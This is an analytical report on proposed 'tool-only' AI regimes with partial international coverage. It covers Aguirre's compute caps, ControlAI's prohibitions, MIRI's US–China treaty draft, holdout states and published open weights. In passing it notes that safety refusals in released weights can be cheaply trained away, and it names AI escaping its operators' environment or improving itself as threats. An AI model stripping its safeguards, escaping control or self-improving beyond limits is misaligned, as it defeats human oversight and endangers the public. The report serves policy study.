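# Tool-only AI regimes with partial international coverage: states that stay outside and open-weight models released abroad

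## What a tool-only regime restricts and where the gaps open

A tool-only regime is a set of rules that permits narrow or non-autonomous artificial intelligence (AI) and forbids or caps the development of general, autonomous AI. A narrow system does one kind of task. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is superhuman at that task but can't do others. A general system can do most intellectual work and pursue goals with little supervision. Supporters of a tool-only regime argue that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that people could get most of what they want from AI in science, medicine and business without it.

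As of December 2026, no state has adopted a tool-only regime, and the few existing proposals share a difficulty. A law binds only people within reach of the state that made it, and more than one state can train advanced AI. A non-party (a state the regime does not bind) could keep training such systems if it had enough chips and engineers. China is the most important case. Developers there could also publish their models, and anyone in the world could then download them.

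### Where the proposals draw the line

*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that is strongly autonomous, general and intelligent. A system is strongly autonomous if it carries out long tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it handles tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the things it does best. A system that lacks at least one of these properties is, roughly, a tool. Examples include AlphaFold, which is only intelligent, and self-driving cars, which are only autonomous. An expert adviser that answers questions on any subject but takes no action of its own would lack only autonomy. Aguirre would allow it if independent auditors and a national authority accepted the developer's case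 that it was safe.

Aguirre's absolute prohibition uses a cruder criterion, the amount of computation. It covers any model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) or run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Below those caps, even a system with all three properties is allowed if its developer gets approval before training and then guarantees that the risk stays within set bounds. The developer is also strictly liable, meaning it must pay for harm even if no one proves fault. Aguirre expects that burden to deter most companies from trying. The design has two parts because officials can count operations, whereas experts will not agree on when general intelligence arrives.

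By Aguirre's rough conversion, a thousand Nvidia H100 chips perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so they would need around four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The cap is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and no trained model had reached it by March 2025. But a fixed cap would soon allow more capable models, because algorithms are becoming more efficient. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If general models followed the same curve, in five years a developer could use about 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. He accepts that regulators might have to keep lowering the limit.

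*A Narrow Path*, by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, focuses instead on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across a general range of tasks. It proposes preventing anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. The first phase of the plan would pass national laws to stop dangerous development, the second would create international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry, and the third would set up a slower scientific programme for powerful AI under human control.

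ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, sets out the four prohibitions most clearly. Developers may not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that improves other AI, AI that escapes the computing environment in which its operators placed it, or "unbounded" AI. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explains the last term in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Someone who trains a network on images of tumours can say with some confidence, before anyone uses it, that it will not hack a bank. Developers of large chatbots cannot make comparable predictions, and they continue to discover new abilities months after release. Miotti thinks developers could in principle bound a general system too, for instance by proving that its training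 data contained no chemistry. He therefore distinguishes between predictable and unpredictable systems, which differs slightly from Aguirre's distinction between tools and agents.

ControlAI would back up the bans by requiring a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, any data centre above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about a hundred H100s on Aguirre's conversion), and each application built on a licensed model. Because better algorithms could keep a capable model below a compute threshold, Miotti would add a performance test, under which a model that outperforms human remote workers would count as having crossed the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would have states agree to halt work towards superintelligence.

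### Whom the rules bind

Both plans would start before every country has joined. Under Aguirre's plan, the US government would first ask every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there to stop training runs above the cap. It would press other governments to do the same and warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Registration of large training runs and controls built into the chips would follow. The United States, China and any other state with advanced chip factories would negotiate a treaty only after these steps, and the treaty would include an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would deny high-end hardware to states outside the treaty and give technical help to those that joined.

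*The Direct Institutional Plan* describes a first phase in which ControlAI addresses countries one by one, with country-specific briefs on policies that governments could enact immediately. In its submission to the US government, ControlAI hoped for a later deal in which states such as Britain, France and China would accept American standards. Miotti describes a looser arrangement in the podcast, in which some countries agree, then monitor and sanction those that do not follow.

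Both plans expect a period of partial coverage, when the rules apply to only part of the world's relevant computing power, talent and chip supply. Aguirre acknowledges that a developer can usually get around a local ban by moving elsewhere, so he lists prohibited development among the matters for international agreement. He is confident that such an agreement could work because advanced chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make, and a few companies control their supply, but a finished model is a file that can be easily copied.

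### Why nobody can recall a published model

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights hold everything the model has learned. If a developer keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send in questions, the developer, or a court with power over it, can switch the service off. A developer can also publish the weights, which are then called open weights, and other people can run and modify them on their own machines.

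The think tank Centre for Future Generations, in *Beyond the binary*, describes such a release as having "no undo button". Each download is a complete copy that works without further contact with the publisher and can be copied without limit. It keeps working even if the developer deletes the original or a government orders a website to take it down. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals are stored in the same weights as the rest of the model's behaviour, and anyone who has the file can train them away at little cost. The Centre also cites research in which users weakened these safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Aguirre therefore does not exempt open-weight models from his safety rules, and he tells regulators to assume that users will remove any guardrail they can.

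In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti objects to calling open-weight models "open source", since their publishers rarely release what others would need to rebuild them. The correction is fair, but it matters less to a tool-only regime than one might expect. Compute caps and training licences apply when a model is trained, and anyone who downloads the weights can use the model without training it. A state that can monitor its data centres can still see some of the heaviest use, because a very large model needs a rack of data-centre chips to run at a useful speed, but smaller models run on an ordinary computer.

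The licence released with a model's weights lets the publisher sue a user who breaks its terms, but only if the publisher can find the user, can bring the case before a court with jurisdiction, and wants to sue. A developer in a non-party state who wants the widest possible adoption has little reason to write restrictive terms and even less to enforce them. Border controls are no more effective, because customs officers inspect goods, while software, in Aguirre's phrase, "crosses borders trivially". A contributor to an online discussion, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, recalls that US export rules once made it unlawful to send strong encryption software abroad, and that the software got out anyway.

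The encryption case also shows what a law can still do. A party can make it illegal to run or sell services on a model from an offshore release (weights published from a jurisdiction outside the regime). Banks, hospitals and listed companies would mostly obey. A person with a copy on a private machine is much harder to find, and Miotti acknowledges that the further a dangerous model has spread, the more surveillance a state needs to govern it.

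### Four kinds of damage

Suppose the United States, the European Union and Japan adopt Aguirre's caps and China stays outside. A Chinese company trains a general, autonomous agent with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the limit, and publishes the weights.

*Use inside party states.* A freight company in Rotterdam downloads the agent and lets it run purchasing, contracts and customer accounts without supervision. Its home government has forbidden European developers to build such a system but now faces the system's risks, while its own AI companies have given up the revenue. This damage depends on the weights being published. If the Chinese company had kept them private and sold access over the internet, European regulators could have partly blocked the service and the payments.

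Even perfect enforcement within the party states would not prevent harm from agents used elsewhere. For example, a criminal group in a country that never joined could remove the agent's safeguards and use it to hack American hospitals, without anyone in a party state breaking a rule. The Chinese government and Chinese companies could use the agent as they liked even if its weights were never published, but open weights give the same freedom to every other state and to groups that no state controls.

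Competition from outside the regime can push member states to withdraw. Companies in Shenzhen and Singapore run their businesses on the agent and undercut competitors in Rotterdam. Defence ministries in member states see foreign armed forces using it for planning. Sooner or later a government asks why it is keeping to a limit that others ignore. Miotti, speaking to the Future of Life Institute, expects agreements to break down this way. Each withdrawal then puts the remaining members at a greater disadvantage. A strong model that China kept to itself would create the same pressure, so this can happen without open weights.

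Aguirre rejects the premise behind such a withdrawal, arguing that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it, so a state that races ahead would gain nothing it could keep. Even if he is right about fully general, superhuman systems, his argument doesn't cover the wide range of weaker agents that are useful enough to win contracts or battles and still under their owners' control. A government could therefore accept his argument about superhuman systems and still leave the regime to protect its trade over the next five years.

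Others can develop the published weights further. A small laboratory could spend 10²⁴ FLOP on making the agent better at AI research. Aguirre foresaw this and wrote an accounting rule against it. Under the rule, a model made by adapting another model's weights (a derivative model) or by training on another model's outputs (distillation) carries the earlier model's training compute as well as its own. The laboratory's model therefore counts as slightly more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and is illegal. But the authority would have to know where the model came from, and it could observe only a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the size at which Aguirre's plan requires registration. If the laboratory is in a non-party, the rule does not apply to it. It can publish its improved version, and others can then continue work on general AI from a more capable model even if the original company has stopped. An agent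 that is good at AI research would also give every holder AI that improves AI, which ControlAI's plan forbids. Miotti treats that ban as crucial because AI that can improve itself could break through any other limit placed on it.

The four kinds of damage call for different remedies. Penalties on companies and pressure on hosting sites reduce use at home but do nothing about the attack on the hospitals. Chip controls can slow a non-party's next training run and limit how many copies of a model it can operate, but they cannot retrieve a model file that has already been released. Trade benefits and security guarantees mainly address the temptation to withdraw. A regime could therefore limit one kind of damage and fail to limit another, so anyone who says that partial coverage "works" or "does not work" has to specify which kind they mean.

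Whether a tool-only regime can last without full coverage depends on how much coverage is enough and what the regime can fall back on if it never reaches that level. The coverage needed depends partly on lag, the time by which open models trail the best closed ones, and on whether open developers would keep advancing once the leaders had stopped.

Opinions differ on how much international coverage a tool-only regime needs. Some hold that the regime fails if even one non-party can train or release a competitive general model. Others think an agreement between the United States and China would suffice, because the two could stop or deter everyone else. A third group would start with a smaller coalition and use pressure and incentives to bring in the rest.

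## The view that one capable holdout defeats the regime

A holdout is a non-party able to train or release a competitive general model. On this view, a single holdout is enough to undo a tool-only regime. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made this case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that even if every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed down, by mutual agreement or on a regulator's orders, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He argues that the economic and military value of powerful AI is too great for them to stop and that nobody can force them to. He also can't see what would persuade them. Similarly, he thinks that if one company declines to build a system, others will build it nearly as fast, because the recipe is so simple, mostly data and raw computation.

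### Who argues this way

Trump administration officials cite competition with China as a reason not to pause. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes the remark and disagrees with it. Bessent also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Days later, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump refused, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

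Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an AI treaty gladly and then break it. In their view, American courts would hold American companies to the terms, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet conduct in the Cold War. They also think inspectors would have almost nothing to look at, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. That example concerns how people use a finished model, whereas Aguirre's caps apply to computation, which inspectors at a data centre could at least try to count. Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible input to AI, but they mention it to show how easily buyers get round export controls.

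Some advocates of open models worry instead that Chinese weights will fill any gap Americans leave. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the United States needs more open models of its own to compete with China (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). On a small scale, US policy already treats American and Chinese models differently. In 2026 the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for some weeks. It has taken no such step against Chinese open-weight models, and the Center for American Progress points out that the government's unpublished review scheme for advanced models exempts them.

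Many of the people making these arguments stand to gain from them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story of a race with China to AI companies that benefit from it. For example, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, addressed a full-page newspaper advertisement to Trump the day after the 2025 inauguration. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, makes the opposite accusation in Garekar's article, that companies asking for a slowdown want rules that would hobble newer rivals. Both accusations may be right about motives, but neither shows whether China would stop.

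### The argument in five premises

1. A holdout can build general AI.
2. It has reason to use what it builds, or to publish it.
3. Copies of published weights cross borders, and nobody can recall them.
4. States that abstain lose more than they gain.
5. So the parties leave the regime, or they never join.

Whether a holdout can build general AI is an empirical question about chips, engineers and know-how. How far copies travel is also an empirical question. A holdout's reasons for publishing and a party's willingness to stay are motives, which threats, rewards or a frightening accident might change. The claim about losses combines a forecast of what general AI would do for its owner with a judgement about which outcomes are worst.

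The Centre for Future Generations lists commercial motives for publishing model weights that would apply in any country. A developer may give a model away to win users, or to raise demand for something else it sells. The Centre also gives an example from mid-2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just updated its open-weight model R1, which anyone could download and which scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. The benchmarks didn't measure weapons risk, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but it does show that a company can keep a model's weights private for safety while a rival publishes a model about as capable.

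Holders of the view disagree about how China would hold out. Bessent expects China not to pause at all, whereas Dodge and Hochberg expect it to join and cheat. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, fits Bessent's expectation better because its author believes Chinese leaders would see any limit on their AI as arms control, which they distrust. The difference matters for the design of a regime because better inspection could expose a party that cheats but would do nothing about a state that never signed.

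### The race argument against restraint

This view depends mainly on the claim that abstaining costs more than it gains, which is usually an argument about a race between two governments. If a government abstains and its rival builds general AI, it faces a stronger economy and army with nothing comparable of its own. If the rival abstains, a government that builds gets the lead for itself. Building looks better in both cases, so both governments build, even if each would have preferred that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

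The conclusion depends on what each government would do if it could be sure of the other's restraint. A government that thinks general AI is uncontrollable would not want to win the race alone, because its own system could cause the disaster. It would build only if it feared that its rival would refuse to stop or would cheat. Credible inspection could then persuade both sides to stop, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would work only if cheating also carried a penalty.

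American officials' statements fit both situations. Bessent gave China's refusal as his reason for not pausing. The Center for American Progress notes that Chinese cooperation might therefore change his calculation, or might not. Trump sounds less conditional. He opposes cooperating with China on AI because the United States is ahead, and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

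Critics of the race argument question how much a country would lose by falling behind. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage on a leading model would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little. He also asks why we should assume that owners would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. In testimony to Congress, Beall (2025) distinguished a race with China for commercial dominance from a race towards superintelligence. The usual reasoning about advantage fits the commercial race well, but it applies to the race towards superintelligence only if the winner can control what it has built. Supporters of a tool-only regime deny that anyone yet can.

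One popular reply to the race argument does little to support a tool-only regime. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) argues that concern for safety would affect the race too little to matter. That may well be true of tests and audits carried out while development continues. A ban on general AI would give up far more, so its supporters have to argue that general AI isn't worth having, or that China would give it up too.

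The last premise, that states leave or never join, currently describes the United States at least as well as China. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on testing models and communicating about serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither side has committed to slowing down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). As long as the United States refuses because it expects China to refuse, nobody learns what China would have done. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of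 the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls it "complete BS" that China would not slow down if the United States did.

### Collapse or delay

The strong version of the holdout argument is that competition from outside will drive one party after another to withdraw until the regime collapses. The weak version is that even if no party withdraws, the regime only delays the forbidden system, because the holdout will eventually build it and use or publish it. The weak version is harder to refute, because incentives that kept every party in the regime would prevent collapse but would not stop a non-party from training the system.

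People who accept some form of the argument draw two conclusions from it. One is to compete, as Dodge and Hochberg do when they call for the United States to go as fast as possible while denying chips, tools and talent to China and its allies. The other is to prepare for systems that nobody can keep out. Charles Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, leans this way when he suggests that, if Washington can't fully prevent Chinese developers from gaining a capability, it should attend to how that capability enters markets and infrastructure that it and its allies control. A government can do both, but the failure of a ban is not in itself a reason to race, since someone who expects any general AI to escape control could accept all five premises and still put the money into defences.

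Amodei's January essay falls between the two. He would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies, which he thinks would slow them by a few years. He would have the democracies use that time to build powerful AI more carefully, but still build it first.

### Two objections from inside the argument

Those who expect a holdout to defeat the regime often also say that the holdout depends on the countries it is racing. Dodge and Hochberg describe China as behind in both leading models and the hardware to run them. They believe DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models, and they cite estimates that Western control over key inputs will last another five to ten years. Bessent also told Congress that Chinese firms distil American models. If so, a halt by the leaders would remove one source of the holdout's progress, and the holdout might slow down just when proponents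 of the race argument expect it to pull ahead.

Sun gives the best reply. When foreign chips become scarce, Chinese companies turn to domestic ones, and local governments pay them to do so. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40 per cent of a company's computing costs on Chinese chips and 30 per cent on others. Companies that can no longer distil American models still have a strong incentive to develop their own. Sun accepts that this system would break down if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models. He doesn't think that has happened, and he cites the researcher Lennart Heim, who points out that training a leading model takes only a fraction of a country's total computing capacity. Sun's reply convincingly shows that China would want to continue, but it shows much less about how fast it could progress, since Chinese developers have so far had American models to learn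 from.

The other objection is that delay is worthwhile even if the holdout eventually succeeds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei puts more weight on delay than he did in January. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to learn how to make AI systems behave as intended. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but he thinks current models can. He still thinks the United States can slow down only to the extent that China does not catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

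How long a regime delays general AI depends on how fast the holdout progresses after the leaders stop. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the leaders are two years away from general AI and the holdout is three years away. If the leaders stop and the holdout continues at the same pace, general AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2029, a delay of one year. If losing the leaders' chips and outputs halves the holdout's pace, its three years of work take six, and general AI arrives in 2033, a delay of four years.

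A sceptic can reply that the value of those years depends on who then builds the system. Under Amodei's plans, the companies that gain the time also build the general AI, so they can apply what they have learned. The parties to a tool-only regime don't build general AI, so the first such system comes from the holdout, which may have spent the same years hurrying. This is a serious problem for using Amodei's case for delay to defend a ban, but it has a partial answer. The Center for American Progress suggests that American laboratories might publish their research on controlling AI even if China published nothing, partly because Chinese developers could build it into their open models. Parties could also use the time to strengthen their defences.

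The holdout's motives may also change in the meantime. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments had signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Nobody can count on a crisis that ends so well, but a regime that lasts a few years longer has more chances to bring in the holdout.

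### What would test each premise

Evidence on whether a holdout could build general AI after the leaders had stopped includes how far open models trail closed ones, how much their developers borrow from the leaders, and how chips and engineers are distributed. Chinese release policy and the conduct of open-weight developers elsewhere bear on whether a holdout has reason to publish. Figures on the use of Chinese models and the results of attempts to cut access show how far copies spread in practice. How much a country loses by abstaining depends partly on how well it can protect itself at home. The participation clauses of older treaties, and the pressure their members put on outsiders, provide evidence on whether parties leave or never join.

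## The view that the United States and China are enough

The holdout argument is mostly about China and would be much weaker if China joined. Some people therefore think a regime could begin with an agreement between the United States and China, which would then persuade or compel other countries to join. The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

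The plan would work as a tool-only regime for new systems, though the paper doesn't call it that. It would stop the training of more capable general models but keep research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, legal. Regulators could also exempt self-driving cars and medical technology from the training limits. General models that existed before the agreement could keep running on monitored chips, so the parties would freeze general AI at its current level.

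### The limits on training, chips and research

A developer in a party state could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training in one run. For any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded it. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They set the limit low partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

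To enforce these limits, the parties would track chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (a measure of AI chips' combined speed, in units of one Nvidia H100) would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Owners could not avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings, because chips joined by a link faster than 25 gigabits per second would count as one cluster.

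Governments would start with the largest sites, monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing by using cameras, reading power use and rerunning declared computations. They might also slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, explains that chips training a model together have to exchange a great deal of data, whereas chips answering users' questions do not.

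Like Aguirre's cap, these limits would weaken as algorithms improved. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore restricts research into training general models more efficiently, training across scattered sites, and improving AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. In his talk, Scher called checking this ban one of the plan's weak points.

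An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would run the agreement. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a 15-seat council that would take most decisions by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten members would be elected. The smaller council could respond faster, but other states would have less say. Amendments would take effect once the United States and China agreed, and a French or Indian company would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized training run.

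Scher and colleagues suggest one possible route to the agreement, in stages. The two governments would first declare that they will not start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals or other critical systems, and would begin tracking chips at home. Next they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before making the full agreement. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" of September 2026 covers some of the early steps.

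### What happens to states outside

Under Article I, each party must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" that other parties take to prevent superintelligence in non-party states. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, explains that a party need not enforce the ban abroad itself. For example, a government could decline to join sanctions against a neighbour, but it could not obstruct them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires less of its nuclear-armed members, who promise only not to help others obtain the weapons. MIRI considers that promise too weak for a technology that it believes could kill everyone if a single state built it.

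Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the equipment for making them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Even between parties, a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both council members. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a factory keeps producing them, so this rule is meant to guard against a state that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. Non-parties could still rent computing power from data centres in party states, where inspectors would see any large training run. The coalition could cut off these rentals too if allowing them proved too generous.

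The research ban would also affect work outside the parties' borders. Parties may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply chips for it. In a November 2025 reply to critics, MIRI says researchers who move abroad to evade the ban should know they risk arrest. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a non-party to hire.

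If a non-party still appeared to be working towards superintelligence, the parties would restrict trade, freeze assets, impose visa bans and appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions" under Article XII, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The acting party must have credible evidence, do only what is necessary and proportionate, and publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

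The same article would apply to a state that had left the agreement. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

### Published weights

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights already in circulation. They try instead to prevent large modifications by limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP. The limit would be hard to enforce against training runs just above it, because 16 H100s, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, would reach it in about ten weeks.

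No article deals specifically with new weights published by a non-party. The coalition could act against the data centre before training finished, but a later strike would leave every downloaded copy intact. MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from non-parties, which would affect a foreign company selling access to its model. The ban would do little about a company in a party state that downloaded the model and ran it privately.

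Monitoring chips would help less with controlling the use of existing models than with controlling training. The authors consider the training of a new model much easier to detect than the dangerous use of an existing one, and they warn that a model dangerous just to run would require more invasive controls than their draft contains. The draft also counts each training run separately, without Aguirre's rule that an adapted model's total includes the compute used to train the original. A company in a country that is party to the agreement could therefore develop a model released abroad further, under the same limits that apply to older models.

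The authors could defend these gaps by pointing out that in August 2025 they saw no model whose use alone would obviously speed the arrival of superintelligence. That judgement is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. The plan therefore depends heavily on preventing any non-party from training a much stronger model.

### Why begin with two

The authors think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. By these estimates, a halt in only the two countries would be enough to start the regime but not to sustain it.

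Supporters of this view expect other countries to follow because most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. Members could use supervised chips and existing models, while non-members would lose access to new hardware. A state outside the agreement would also find it hard to play the two powers against each other. This is an advantage over earlier sanctions campaigns. North Korea, for instance, has survived sanctions partly because China kept trading with it.

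The United States and China would still need some help at the outset. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as necessary participants because their companies hold crucial positions in the chip supply chain. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under a separate arrangement, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for the AI agreement.

In the long run, MIRI wants adherence at least equal to that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty, North Korea left it, and all four acquired nuclear weapons. A nuclear regime can survive four such failures, but MIRI believes that a single superintelligence could end human civilisation. By that standard, even near-universal membership would not be enough without some way to stop the remaining states from building one.

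To argue that the United States and China could cooperate, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, and the Chinese Communists and Nationalists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. In these cases, however, the allies faced an army that everybody could see. The essay concedes that a critic might deny that superintelligence is a clear or external threat, and replies that the danger should become clearer with time.

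### What a third state could do in the first year

Export controls do nothing about the chips a state already has. The table uses the paper's assumption that chips run at half their top speed and extends the paper's figures to a full year.

| H100-equivalents outside the regime | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Largest training run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 100 | 117 days | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
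| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore pass the draft's main limit on its second day outside the regime, and within a year it could complete a run 300 times larger. It could also start from the best published weights and ignore the limit on further training. The state would still need skilled researchers and good data to build a frontier model. But the number of unmonitored chips matters more than the coalition's share of the total, as Scher and colleagues themselves argue when they explain why governments must find existing chips.

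Proponents of this view would recruit the countries with the most chips first and watch the others closely. They believe intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size and power use, but they are much less sure about those below about 1,000. Chips outside the coalition would fail or become obsolete over several years, and the coalition would refuse to replace them. These measures could keep a poorly equipped state from catching up, but the coalition would have to buy off, sabotage or bomb a state that began the first year with a large data centre.

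Better algorithms could also help a state with few chips. MIRI acknowledges that algorithmic progress outside the coalition might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, but expects this to take many years. A month later, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match a given level of ability might fall 60-fold each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall a hundredfold in just over a year, rather than the roughly four years implied by the older threefold rate. The research ban should slow progress a good deal, since many leading researchers work in countries that would join the agreement. Even so, the higher rate would leave the coalition much less time to bring in the remaining states.

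### Whether reluctance would spread

MIRI says that reluctance to join could spread. Companies that obey the rules would fear competitors that don't, and would lobby their governments to stay out. Companies already outside the agreement would lobby too, because they could make enormous profits from a more capable model without paying for the catastrophe it might cause. Small states might balk at the cost of monitoring non-parties, which would be highest at the beginning, when there were many non-parties and few members to share the work. Some states might join and secretly move their research to a non-party country.

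In response, MIRI proposes having the United States and China bear most of the early monitoring costs, giving poorer members technical help and access to computing clusters, and banning competing AI services from nonmember countries. The ban would protect members' AI companies better than the rest of their economies. A carmaker in a nonmember country could use a forbidden model to design cheaper cars, and the ban would not cover the cars because they are not an AI service.

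The draft contains a stronger answer that gets little emphasis. Members would keep their existing general models, so a company outside the regime would gain no advantage from a new model until that model surpassed theirs. If the United States and China joined, most outsiders would start well behind, and the pressure to defect would be weak in the first year or two and grow as they caught up. This favours an early agreement between the two countries, provided they use that time to recruit others.

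### Whether force against non-parties is credible or lawful

The paper cites several cases where states used force or sabotage against weapons programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The 1998 bombing of Iraq followed its failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. A threat of force would be far less believable against Russia or India, or against the United States or China if one of them left the agreement. The paper suggests that the two powers could prepare for a withdrawal by installing switches that let each shut down the other's data centres, though the draft itself does not include this.

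Article XII also has a low threshold, because under the definitions, unauthorised development above the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company outside the regime could cross 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days with a thousand H100s, which would cost around $31 million at the draft's 2025 prices. The coalition would be unlikely to bomb a country over a model weaker than many already in circulation, and the proportionality requirement should rule it out. But if the coalition ignored small violations, outsiders would have to guess which ones it would punish.

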